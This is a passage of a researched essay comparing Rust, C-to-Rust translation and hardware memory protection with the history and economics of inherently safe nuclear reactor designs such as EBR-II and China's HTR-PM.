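A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. In the C example, the faulty fuel reading overwrote the autopilot's target altitude. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach describes a C password checker that an intruder can fool in the same way, by typing a password long enough to overwrite the record of whether it was correct. In another common error, "use after free", the program gives back a piece of memory, the system reuses it, and part of the program keeps using the old address.

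Attackers can often use memory-safety errors to take control of the whole machine. Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on the problem, says these errors account for roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows.

Memory-safe languages have existed for decades. Java checks every array index and uses a garbage collector, which periodically finds memory that the program can no longer reach and frees only that. This prevents a program from using memory after it has been freed, but the collector takes processor time and needs spare memory. In 2005 the computer scientists Matthew Hertz and Emery Berger found that a good collector could match the speed of manual memory management if it had five times as much memory, but that programs ran about 70 per cent slower with only twice as much.

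Many garbage collectors also pause the program at unpredictable moments. If a sound driver must supply new samples every 5 milliseconds and the collector pauses it for 20, the listener hears a gap. Operating systems must arrange data exactly as the hardware expects, which is hard in a language that hides memory addresses. Business software could tolerate these drawbacks, and much of it moved to Java and similar languages. Operating systems, browsers and firmware mostly stayed in C and C++.

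### How Rust checks memory before the program runs

Rust has no garbage collector. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler adds code that frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data. Several can read it at once, or one can change it, but nobody can change it while others are still reading. This program breaks that rule:

```
let mut fares = vec![4, 7];
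let first = &fares[0];
fares.push(9);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a list of two fares, and the second borrows a reference to the first fare. The third line adds another fare. If the list has no room for it, the program moves the list to a larger piece of memory and frees the old piece, so the reference points to freed memory. The fourth line then tries to print the value the reference points to.

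A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, which may appear to work because the freed memory can still hold the old number for a while. Rust's compiler rejects it because the third line changes the list before the fourth uses the borrowed reference. If the programmer swaps those two lines, the program compiles.

This check adds nothing to the running time, but Rust does other checks while the program runs. Like Ada, it compares an array index with the array's length and stops the program if the index is too large. A memory-safe program can therefore still crash. Wallach traces a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to Rust code that stopped by design.

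*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) describes Rust's speed as comparable to that of C and C++. The loss of capability mainly affects programmers, who have to learn the ownership rules and restructure some correct programs that the compiler rejects.

### What unsafe blocks leave unproved

Some necessary operations, such as controlling hardware directly or calling a C library, cannot pass the ownership check. Rust allows them inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes responsibility for following the memory rules. The rest of the program is memory-safe only if every unsafe block is correct. This still saves reviewers a lot of work, because they can concentrate on a small part of the code.

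Nearly every Rust program depends on the standard library, which contains unsafe blocks. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs there, including some that safe code could trigger. Calls to other languages are another weak point. McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, note that code in those languages can conflict with Rust's rules, and that the only tool that could check a running program against those rules could not find bugs in foreign functions.

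Proof can close some of these gaps. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a contest in which contestants try to prove that Rust's standard library is free of such errors (Rust Foundation, *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*). According to Cook et al., the library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks.

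Memory safety is also a narrow property, and a memory-safe program can still give wrong answers. But memory safety means the same thing for every program, so Rust's designers could build its specification into the language once. SPARK users get a similar benefit when they prove only that a program has no run-time errors.

### Who paid for Rust

Some of Rust's central ideas came from academic research. In the early 2000s, researchers at AT&T Labs and Cornell University developed Cyclone, a safe dialect of C, partly with US government grants. Its compiler tracked how long each region of memory would stay valid. Few programmers used Cyclone, but Rust's designers list it among their influences.

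Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, started Rust as a personal project in 2006. Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009 because it wanted a browser engine that could use several processor cores without memory errors. Mozilla paid for a team through the first stable release in 2015 and then put Rust code into Firefox. Like RATP and Airbus, Mozilla was funding a tool for its own product, so it had a reason to make the tool practical.

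In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about a quarter of its staff, including many people who worked on Rust. Larger companies already depended on the language, and in February 2021 AWS, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla set up the Rust Foundation to support it. Google gave the foundation another $1 million in 2024. Unlike many funded technologies, Rust kept gaining use after its original sponsor cut back.

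Public money still played a smaller part. A European research grant paid for RustBelt, which produced a machine-checked proof that a simplified version of Rust's ownership rules works as intended.

### What became of the government guidance

Google's Android team began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The US National Security Agency first recommended them publicly in 2022, and the White House followed in February 2024 with the report *Back to the Building Blocks*. Later that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI asked makers of critical software to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026. The request was voluntary and carried no penalty for missing the date.

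The 2024 White House report is now in an archive of the Biden administration's website, but the NSA and CISA issued similar guidance in 2025, after the change of government. In September 2026, Okhravi and colleagues still cited both documents as national policy, though they described only encouragement and practical advice, and no duty to comply.

The guidance came too late to explain Android's change of direction. It may have helped engineers elsewhere persuade their managers, but the published evidence doesn't show how often that happened. The order was reversed for Ada, which became a binding requirement before programmers were convinced by its tools.

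### What Google measured in Android

Memory errors caused 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. Google's yearly count of memory flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because people reported more flaws of other kinds.

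Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a buffer overflow in an image library. Engineers fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

Google claims a reduction of more than a thousandfold, although the raw ratio is 5,000. This caution is reasonable because finding only one flaw could easily be luck. By the usual statistical standard, a count of one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines. Even that rate would be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate, so luck can't explain the difference.

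About 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep thinks that extra scrutiny and the many checks Rust still makes inside these blocks help keep the number down.

A bigger problem is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. If they have found only one in fifty of the Rust flaws so far, the true density would be 10 per million lines, still a hundred times lower than in C and C++. Teams may also have used Rust for different kinds of components. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but only very large errors would erase Rust's advantage.

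The productivity figures are easier to dispute. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25 per cent less time in review and needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions. Google compared changes of similar size by its Android engineers, many of whom write both languages.

But Google didn't assign the languages at random. Rust changes may more often involve new components with clean designs, while C++ changes may disturb old code that many other components depend on. Engineers who chose Rust early may also have been unusually careful, though this explanation has become less convincing because Rust's withdrawal rate kept falling as Android's developers wrote more of their new code in it. Google is also a committed adopter, and it published charts without the underlying data.

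The figures are good evidence that Rust did not slow Google down, but they don't show that another company would see a fourfold improvement. They also provide little evidence of whether builders will accept a worse product in exchange for proof, since Google apparently didn't have to. Years of spending by Mozilla and others had already removed most of the penalty for using Rust.

### Why Google could leave the old code alone

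Google achieved this decline without rewriting most of Android. In 2024 it explained that memory flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. It cited its own records and a 2022 study of vulnerability lifetimes by Alexopoulos and colleagues. Based on these figures, five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

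Suppose a company's new C++ code adds 100 memory flaws a year, and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the lifetime Google used in its simulation. The company then has about 250 flaws at any time. If it switches to Rust for all new code, about 34 of them will remain after five years, even if nobody rewrites old code. If it instead rewrites all code more than five years old, it removes 34 flaws immediately, but its new C++ code keeps adding more.

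Google simulated a more gradual move to memory-safe languages, over ten years, in a codebase that doubled in size every six years. The number of simulated flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grew.

This strategy works only if new Rust code can work with old C++ code, so Google paid for tools that connect the two. Each team could then write its next component in Rust and keep everything else. Existing systems were a much smaller obstacle than they had been for the A1 operating systems, whose buyers had to replace a whole computer to get a safer one.

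An important weakness of Google's calculation is that it relies on records of flaws somebody found, and old code may contain many that nobody has looked for. AI agents can now search such code cheaply, and Microsoft's researchers have used them to search Rust's standard library. If attackers use such agents on old C programs, leaving those programs alone will become riskier.

### TRACTOR and the price of translating old code

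There is a great deal of old code to protect. Hurley (2024) cites a report by several countries' agencies that found memory-unsafe code in 52 per cent of 172 critical open-source projects. Wallach quotes an industry estimate, without naming its source, that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. That is well above the $150 a line that Reifer reported for weapons software in Ada, even allowing for inflation since the 1990s.

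DARPA announced its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024, noting that long-lived defence systems depend disproportionately on languages like C (DARPA, 2024). Six teams started work in June 2025. One of them, a group from four universities, received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*.

Older tools could already translate C to Rust mechanically, but they put most of the result in unsafe blocks, so the compiler could not rule out the original errors. DARPA wants code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Most teams now use language models, which have improved quickly at this task. OpenAI's o1 model solved 15 per cent of the translation problems in *CRUST-Bench*, an earlier test set, or 37 per cent when it could use error messages to repair its work.

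TRACTOR's first evaluation used 150 C programs. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six teams passed 82.2 per cent on average, ranging from 48.0 to 98.7 per cent. The second set has 80 harder projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. Intel's team translated up to 75 of them so that they passed every test, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026).

Intel also tried a much larger program, a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for tracking versions of files. It had about 112,000 lines of C. The system translated some 4,600 functions and other pieces at an average of 55 cents each, or about $2,500. The result compiled with no unsafe blocks, but several commands crashed and some functions were missing. After another $6.50 in model fees and eight hours of human work, the program completed the official benchmark script, and one command gave exactly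 the right output on a large test case.

The translation cost about 2.3 cents a line. At that rate, a billion lines would cost $23 million in model fees, a tiny fraction of $1 trillion. But Intel's engineers had not shown that the whole program behaved like the original, and somebody would have to show this before a bank or an air force could rely on the translation. Language models have made the new code cheap to write, so most of the remaining cost is in checking it.

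Translations from C to Rust are often poorly checked against the original C. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined eleven translators whose makers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. It found 160 defects, with at least one from every translator. Rust's ownership rules do not prevent mistakes like the one in a translated command that printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes.

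Hassnain also found a faulty translation that had supposedly passed a formal check. The C function computes n(2n − 1), but the Rust version computes n², so for n = 3 they return 15 and 9. The released check had a mistake in its setup, so it never reached the step that compared the two programs. Fixing the setup would not have been enough, because the check considered only 0 and 1 as inputs to the original, and the two formulas agree for both.

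TRACTOR's official scores are also based on tests, and Okhravi and colleagues do not claim that a translation that passes is equivalent to the original in every case. The university team that received $5 million wants to prove equivalence formally. Wallach says the programme must eventually convince engineers to abandon working C code, and that this will take strong evidence.

Some companies have started large rewrites anyway. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a move to 800,000 lines of Rust that GitHub could not have afforded before AI agents. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to replace the C code of giflib, an image library, without losing speed, but still needed people to oversee the work.

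### CHERI and the cheaper alternative

Hardware can also stop memory errors, and it lets companies keep their C and C++ code. In CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI, every pointer carries the limits of the memory it may use. The processor checks each access and stops the program if the access falls outside those limits. A program cannot forge a pointer with wider limits, and researchers have a machine-checked proof of this for one CHERI processor design. Preventing use-after-free errors requires extra software that finds and cancels pointers to freed memory.

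DARPA began funding CHERI in 2010. In 2019 Britain started Digital Security by Design, a programme with £70 million of public money and a larger contribution from industry. Through the programme, the chip designer Arm built Morello, a prototype CHERI processor, and researchers and companies began receiving test boards in 2022.

CHERI's main drawback is that it needs new processors and changes throughout the software. Its pointers are 128 bits long instead of 64, so programs that store many pointers use more memory. Programmers must recompile their code and fix the parts that assume 64-bit pointers. Processor companies gain little by adopting CHERI before the software is ready, and software companies gain little by preparing for processors that nobody sells. Some smaller firms have developed CHERI chips for embedded devices, but Arm never turned Morello into a commercial product.

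Large chip makers adopted a weaker method called memory tagging. The processor gives each 16-byte piece of memory one of sixteen tags, and each pointer carries a matching tag in previously unused bits. If the tags differ, the processor can stop the program. The tags take up about 3 per cent of memory, and pointers stay the same size. Wallach notes that Apple ships an extended version in the iPhone 17 and in Macs with the M5 chip.

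With random tags, a stray pointer has a one in sixteen chance of matching the memory it reaches. Software can catch simple overflows every time by giving neighbouring pieces of data different tags. Tagging makes attacks much harder, but it doesn't give CHERI's guarantee that a pointer can never go outside its limits. Chip makers settled for the weaker protection of tagging, which they could add to existing product lines without waiting for the rest of the industry.

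## Inherently safe nuclear reactors

A reactor is inherently safe against a particular accident if its physics and materials prevent that accident without any action by pumps, operators or control systems. This makes the design verifiable, because engineers can calculate how hot the fuel would get if all the equipment failed, then switch the equipment off in a real reactor to check the answer. The United States, Germany, South Africa and China have all spent public money on such reactors. Yet utilities mostly order light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

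### How light water got ahead

Cowan's 1990 account of how light water reactors became locked in begins with the US Navy. Around 1950, engineers could choose among many combinations of fuel and coolant, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine and wanted it quickly. He chose pressurised water, and the Navy paid Westinghouse to develop it.

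Politics then favoured reactor designs that were ready to use. In December 1953 President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of nuclear power, and the fastest way to build a power station was to adapt a naval design. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) describes how Rickover's team turned an aircraft-carrier reactor into the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania in less than four years.

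The manufacturers themselves then subsidised the early buyers. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete light-water plants at a fixed price. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) counts 14 such plants and reports that both companies lost heavily on them. But the sales convinced other utilities that the technology was mature, and they ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price in the year and a half after the offer ended. Each order gave engineers more experience with light water and none with rival designs. By 1969 France had given up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water. Cowan concluded that a rival might well have proved better with as much development.

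### The case that the rivals were worse

Gillespie and colleagues, writing as contractors for the US Energy Department, describe the rivals to light-water reactors less favourably. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, helped utilities build demonstration plants of several types. A reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, with sodium coolant and a graphite core, had so many equipment failures that the AEC abandoned the concept in 1964. Another at Piqua, Ohio, which was cooled by an organic liquid, started two years late. The sodium-cooled Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966. After four years of repairs, it produced only 3.4 per cent of its potential output in 1971, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009). The light-water demonstration plants were cheaper and more reliable.

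Even the Navy's choice had some practical basis. Rickover also put a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, the *Seawolf*, but removed it because it leaked and because he found such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

The demonstrations show why a sensible American utility would not have bought one of these rivals in 1963, and Cowan's study explains why the rivals were still so immature. By then the Navy and the AEC had been running light-water reactors for ten years, while Hallam and Piqua were the first plants of their kind and size. Utilities also chose light water before its costs were proven, ordering 70 gigawatts of it before the first full-scale commercial plants had started up. Canada kept developing reactors cooled by heavy water and made them work commercially, so at least one of the designs that failed in the United States could succeed with further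 development.

The designs that lost to light water in the 1960s were not inherently safe in the modern sense, so neither account shows that light water beat a safer reactor. In the sodium-cooled EBR-I, the first US reactor to generate electricity, a rise in power tended to cause a further rise, and the core partly melted in 1955. Most of the designs described below date from the late 1970s and 1980s. Light water's early lead did not suppress these designs, but it meant they had to compete with a technology that already had hundreds of plants, trained operators and its own body of rules.

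### Decay heat and the shape of the core

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat cannot be switched off. It falls from about 6 per cent of full power at shutdown to 1.5 per cent after an hour and 0.5 per cent after a day. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the chain reaction had stopped, but the cores melted because the cooling failed.

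This table compares a typical large water-cooled core with one module of China's HTR-PM. The module's dimensions come from Zhang (2016), the HTR-PM's chief scientist.

| | Large water-cooled core | Small gas-cooled module |
|---|---|---|
| Full power, as heat | 3,400 MW | 250 MW |
| Diameter and height | 3.4 m × 3.7 m | 3 m × 11 m |
| Power per cubic metre | 101 MW | 3.2 MW |
| Decay heat after one hour | 51 MW | 3.8 MW |
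| Decay heat after one day | 17 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Side surface of the core | 40 m² | 104 m² |
| Temperature at which fuel damage becomes serious | about 1,200 °C | about 1,600 °C |

Suppose each core loses all its cooling an hour after shutdown. The fuel and metal in the large core weigh about 125 tonnes and absorb roughly 40 megajoules for each degree of warming. With 51 MW of decay heat, the dry core warms 1.3 °C per second and goes from 300 °C to 1,200 °C in about twelve minutes. The module's 420,000 graphite balls, each the size of a billiard ball with uranium inside, weigh 84 tonnes and absorb about 140 megajoules per degree. With 3.8 MW of decay heat, they warm about 1.6 °C per minute, which leaves many hours for heat to escape through the sides.

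Whether enough heat escapes depends on the core's width. In a long cylinder that loses heat only through its sides, the centre is hotter than the edge by

qR² / 4k

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, R is the radius and k measures how well the material conducts heat. After a day, q in the module is about 16,000 watts per cubic metre. With a radius of 1.5 metres and an assumed k of 20, the centre is about 450 °C hotter than the edge. Detailed calculations that follow the heat over time put the peak fuel temperature at about 1,500 °C, which is below the limit. For the large core, the same formula gives 18,000 °C, which simply means that the core would melt long before it could cool itself this way.

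The result depends heavily on k, the effective thermal conductivity of the pebble bed, so the HTR-PM team built a rig three metres across to measure it in a heated bed of graphite balls. Inherent safety arguments typically use only a few quantities, each of which engineers can measure.

### Why the safety costs money

The same formula explains why the safe design is less capable. If designers double the module's width and keep its height and power density, it produces four times as much power, but the temperature difference between centre and edge also quadruples, to 1,800 °C. Lowering the power density would reduce that difference, but the same output would then require a bigger vessel. The module is safe because it produces little heat for its size, which also limits how much electricity each vessel can generate.

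The Chinese designers tried to get around this with a 458 MW ring-shaped core with no fuel in the middle. One version needed a central graphite column that operators would have to replace during the reactor's life. Another used loose graphite balls, but the boundary between the balls and the fuel was hard to demonstrate to the regulator. In 2006 the designers settled for two 250 MW modules.

Matching one large reactor takes about fourteen such modules, each with its own vessel, steam generator and control rods. A common engineering rule of thumb is that equipment cost rises with the 0.6 power of its size. By that rule, fourteen small reactors would cost about 2.8 times as much as one large one.

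Zhang argues that the cost penalty is much smaller, because the reactor vessel and its internal parts account for only about 2 per cent of the cost of a Chinese water-cooled plant. Even if they cost ten times as much, the plant's price would rise by less than 20 per cent. Six modules can also share one turbine and many other systems. Zhang used the HTR-PM's supply contracts to estimate that a large plant made of such modules would cost 10 to 20 per cent more than a water-cooled one, and that its electricity would cost 0.48 yuan per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.40. This estimate is plausible for a mature industry, but it comes from the reactor's designers and assumes that the plant runs as reliably as its competitors.

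### Sweden's PIUS

PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety) was an attempt to make a water-cooled reactor inherently safe. The Swedish manufacturer ASEA-Atom, which the state half-owned until 1982, began designing it in the late 1970s. The core sat at the bottom of a large pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops the chain reaction.

In PIUS, open passages connected the reactor's cooling circuit to a pool of boron water. In normal operation, the pumps kept the pressures balanced so that the boron water stayed out. If a pump stopped or the core overheated, the balance failed and boron water flowed in without any valve having to open, which shut the reactor down and cooled it for about a week. This design let PIUS keep a fairly compact core, but it needed an enormous concrete pressure vessel to hold the pool, and a small disturbance in the flow could shut the plant down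 unnecessarily.

ASEA-Atom tested the idea in laboratory rigs, and US regulators began a preliminary review in the early 1990s, but no utility ordered a PIUS reactor. Swedish voters had backed a phase-out of nuclear power in a 1980 referendum, so the company had no home market for a first plant, and few utilities elsewhere were buying reactors. We can therefore infer little from PIUS about whether buyers would have accepted its penalty if demand for reactors had been stronger.

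### EBR-II and the Integral Fast Reactor

The United States got much further with a sodium-cooled design. EBR-II, a small government reactor in Idaho, produced 62.5 MW of heat and 20 MW of electricity. On 3 April 1986, its operators ran two tests before an international audience, both from full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. In the first, they stopped the main coolant pumps. The core heated up for about 90 seconds, then cooled as the chain reaction died away.

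In the second test, they cut off the reactor's route for removing heat. *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant to large steam pressure changes* reports that the sodium entering the core warmed by only about 45 °C before the reactor shut itself down. In both tests, the reactor shut down mainly because of thermal expansion. As the core got hotter, its parts moved slightly apart, so more neutrons escaped and fewer atoms split. Neither test damaged the core or the plant, according to *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests*.

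These tests were more demanding than a demonstration of decay-heat removal, because the reactor's physics also had to stop the chain reaction. But neutrons escape more easily from a small core, so a large sodium-cooled reactor would need its own analysis and tests.

EBR-II was the test bed for the Integral Fast Reactor, which would have recycled its own fuel on site. Argonne National Laboratory developed the Integral Fast Reactor after Congress stopped paying for the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983, by which time Clinch River's estimated cost had risen from $699 million to more than $4 billion. Argonne's programme had received $730 million since 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Balancing Politics and Plutonium*. President Clinton proposed ending it in February 1994, a week before the Energy Department gave Yoon Chang, one of the programme's leaders, a prestigious prize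 for the work.

The House voted by a wide margin to end the programme (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Pork Barrel — 2*, 1994), but the Senate voted 52 to 46 to set aside an amendment that would have ended it (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 570*). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to end the programme, and EBR-II began to shut down that September. Charles Till, the head of the project, said that stopping would cost $450 million over five years, the same as finishing the research. Finishing the research would still not have produced a commercial reactor, which Congress's technology office did not expect before 2010.

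Opponents objected to the reactor's purpose, cost and proliferation risk, and hardly any opposed it because they doubted the 1986 tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Gives Breeder Reactor Ax, Many Scientists Lined Up Against It* reports that uranium had become cheap, so a reactor that used less of it had lost its main purpose. Expert panels also rejected later uses for it, such as burning surplus plutonium, mostly because of cost and delay. Others feared that the recycling technology would help countries make weapons. Cochran and colleagues, long-standing critics of such reactors, also judge that proliferation and cost contributed more than safety to the failure of the US breeder programme.

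Inherent safety had been combined with fuel recycling, and the combination failed because of the recycling. This was partly a result of how the AEC had spent its money. Rofer, who worked at Los Alamos at the time, says that from about 1968 the AEC's reactor division dropped other designs, and much of its safety research, to concentrate on breeders. By 1974 the government had spent about $1.8 billion on sodium-cooled breeders. In the early 1970s the AEC rejected Oak Ridge National Laboratory's $350 million proposal for a reactor with molten-salt fuel, partly because it would breed less new fuel. Breeders were a well-funded alternative to light-water reactors for decades, but officials had chosen them to save uranium.

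### Pebble beds in Germany and South Africa

In a pebble-bed reactor, fuel balls move slowly down through the core while helium carries away their heat. German companies and laboratories developed the idea with government support. Their first reactor, the 13 MW AVR at Jülich, ran for 21 years and was available for use 66 per cent of the time, which is good for an experimental plant. Engineers cannot easily put thermometers into a moving pile of balls, so in 1986 researchers sent balls containing small melting wires through the core. They found places more than 200 °C hotter than they had calculated, which showed a weakness in the argument from simple physics.

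The next German plant, the 300 MW THTR-300, was too large to cool itself the way the later modules do. It cost around DM 4 billion, mostly public money. Control rods pushed into the pile broke some of the balls, and in May 1986, just after the Chernobyl accident, the plant released radioactive dust. Its owners closed it in 1989, after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. GRS, Germany's expert organisation for reactor safety, gives technical, safety and economic reasons for the closure in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*.

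In the 1980s Siemens and its subsidiary Interatom designed a much smaller module that could lose its decay heat without any equipment. This design best met the safety goal, but they never built it because German utilities did not want to order a new type of reactor after THTR-300 and Chernobyl.

South Africa took up the idea in the 1990s, mainly through its state electricity company, Eskom. To make the reactor profitable, its designers raised the module's power and planned to drive a turbine directly with hot helium, which made the engineering harder. The government ended its support in 2010, after spending about 9 billion rand without finding a customer or a major outside investor.

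### China's HTR-PM

Tsinghua University began work on gas-cooled reactors in the mid-1970s and built a 10 MW test reactor in the 1990s with help from German scientists. In 2006 the Chinese government made a commercial-scale plant one of sixteen national science and technology projects. Zhang calls this support crucial to the project's survival. The team had to develop and test its own helium blower, steam generator and fuel-handling machines. It could not simply buy the German design, because the Germans had never built it, some of the German companies had closed and their engineers were growing old.

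Construction began at Shidao Bay in December 2012 on two reactor modules that drive one turbine. The plant was due to supply the grid after 59 months but took nine years, and it began commercial operation in December 2023.

In August and September 2023 the operators tested each module in turn by switching off its power supply. The blowers and water pumps stopped, and the operators closed off the steam generators, so heat could leave only through the reactor's walls. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that the tests began at 200 MW per module. Both modules cooled down without emergency cooling, the first such result at commercial scale.

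The tests ran at 200 MW, which is 80 per cent of the 250 MW in the original design, although some accounts describe them as full-power tests. In the rough calculation above, 20 per cent less decay heat would make the centre of the core about 360 °C hotter than its edge, instead of 450 °C. The control rods also went in as usual, and the helium stayed under pressure, which helps to spread the heat. The tests confirmed that decay heat can escape, but engineers still rely on calculation for the worst case, in which the helium leaks out at full design power. Japan's national atomic energy agency, JAEA, has tested a much smaller gas-cooled reactor at full power with the circulators stopped and the control rods held out.

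GRS objects to calling the HTR-PM inherently safe, and prefers to say that it has inherently safe characteristics. Steam in the generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so a broken pipe could let water into the core, where it would speed up the chain reaction and corrode the graphite. Air could also get in if there were two leaks at once. The designers have reduced these risks by placing the steam generator lower than the core and adding ways to isolate it, but these measures rely partly on equipment that could fail. Like a formal proof, an inherent safety argument covers only the failures that people thought to include.

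The plant's operating record is poor so far, although it is improving. World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1* gives its net capacity as 150 MW of electricity, against a planned 200 MW. It produced 15.6 per cent of its potential output in 2024 and 43.8 per cent in 2025. In 2024 it ran for 6,329 hours at an average of only 33 MW, while in 2025 it ran for 4,552 hours at an average of 127 MW. The plant can evidently now run near full power, but it does not yet run all year. Most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed, so running at 44 per cent of capacity instead of the 90 per cent common for water-cooled plants roughly doubles the cost of each unit of electricity.

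In Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the designers estimate that its electricity costs about 20 per cent more than that of commercial water-cooled plants. They expect mass production to close the gap. Their options for cutting costs are limited because each module has to stay small. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, says that designers commonly set a module's power at around 200 MW to keep it inherently safe, and add more modules for a larger plant.

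World Nuclear Association's *Xin'an HTR PM 600 2* estimates from satellite data that construction of a follow-on plant started in December 2024. The plant will produce 1,500 MW of heat, as much as six of the original modules. China National Nuclear Corporation owns it, while the Huaneng Group owns the first plant, so a second operator is willing to use the design. Both are state companies, however, and the new generation of plants will supply the petrochemical industry with high-temperature steam, which ordinary water-cooled reactors cannot do. China had 27 reactors under construction in 2024 and had just approved eleven more, most of them water-cooled. The HTR-PM is finding a niche because of its heat, and there is little sign that Chinese utilities will pay more for its safety.

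### When regulators give no credit for a simpler safety case

Most reactor rules were developed for light-water reactors. They require emergency cooling systems, backup electricity and a strong, nearly leak-tight building to contain the effects of a core melt. GRS notes that the requirements on core melting do not directly apply to a reactor like the HTR-PM. Its developer must either install the equipment anyway or persuade the regulator to accept an alternative, which takes new data and has no precedent to draw on. A simpler safety case therefore saves money only if it removes a requirement. Aircraft makers had the same problem with software proofs before regulators accepted proofs in place of tests.

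The Chinese regulator helped by agreeing on special review criteria in 2006, before the main safety review. But the team did not ask it to waive off-site emergency plans, even though removing the need for them was one of the design's main attractions. Those plans matter because a factory that buys heat must be close to the reactor. Zhang writes that a suitable site near a heat customer was very difficult to find, so the first plant makes only electricity, next to several water-cooled reactors. The plant's safety was physically proven before the design gained a waiver or a heat customer.

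Regulators also have good reasons for caution. The HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment building and depends mainly on thin layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each grain of fuel to hold in the radioactive material. Each fuel ball contains about 12,000 grains, and a core contains about 5 billion. If one grain in 100,000 had a faulty coating, 50,000 grains would leak. That might be acceptable, but nobody can inspect every grain. Regulators don't have to verify emergency pumps in this design, but they have to rely on factory records and tests of samples to verify that the fuel was made properly.

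The lack of a conventional containment also hurt gas-cooled reactors politically. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Pork Barrel — 1* recounts that environmental groups cited it in 1994 as an argument against the GT-MHR, a US design. But the House voted 241 to 188 that June to keep the project's $12 million.

### How water-cooled reactors took much of the benefit

While governments funded alternatives, the makers of light-water reactors improved the safety of their own designs. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a large water tank above the reactor. If the plant loses all power, valves open, water flows down by gravity, and natural circulation carries the heat away for three days without any action by the operators. After that, someone has to refill the tank. This is called passive safety, and it is weaker than inherent safety because the valves still have to open and the fuel would still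 melt if the water ran out.

The difference in safety may be small to a buyer. Westinghouse calculated that an AP1000 would suffer core damage about once in two million years, so a hundred of them would have about one accident every 20,000 years. An inherently safe design could at best remove this remaining risk, and few utilities would pay 20 per cent more for that. The AP1000 calculation depends on estimates of how equipment and people fail, which may be too optimistic. A safety argument based on heat conduction can go wrong in fewer ways. But a utility gets a licence either way, and most of the benefit of avoiding a very rare disaster goes to its neighbours.

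Public money also helped the incumbent light-water reactors. In the 2000s the US Energy Department paid for design and certification work on new General Electric and Westinghouse models, and it later provided $8.3 billion in loan guarantees for two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia. The two AP1000s entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a total cost of roughly $35 billion. Passive safety did not make these reactors cheap to build in the United States, but it let utilities buy a safer reactor while keeping familiar fuel, suppliers and rules, much as Google's programmers could adopt Rust without discarding their old code.

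### US demonstration projects since 2005

Congress authorised a gas-cooled demonstration plant in 2005, but the Energy Department decided in 2011 not to proceed to construction after failing to agree with industry on how to share the cost. It tried again in 2020 with the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which offered to pay about half the cost of two plants. TerraPower could receive up to about $2 billion for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and X-energy about $1.2 billion for a pebble-bed plant. X-energy plans to build four modules, totalling 320 MW, at a Dow chemical works in Texas.

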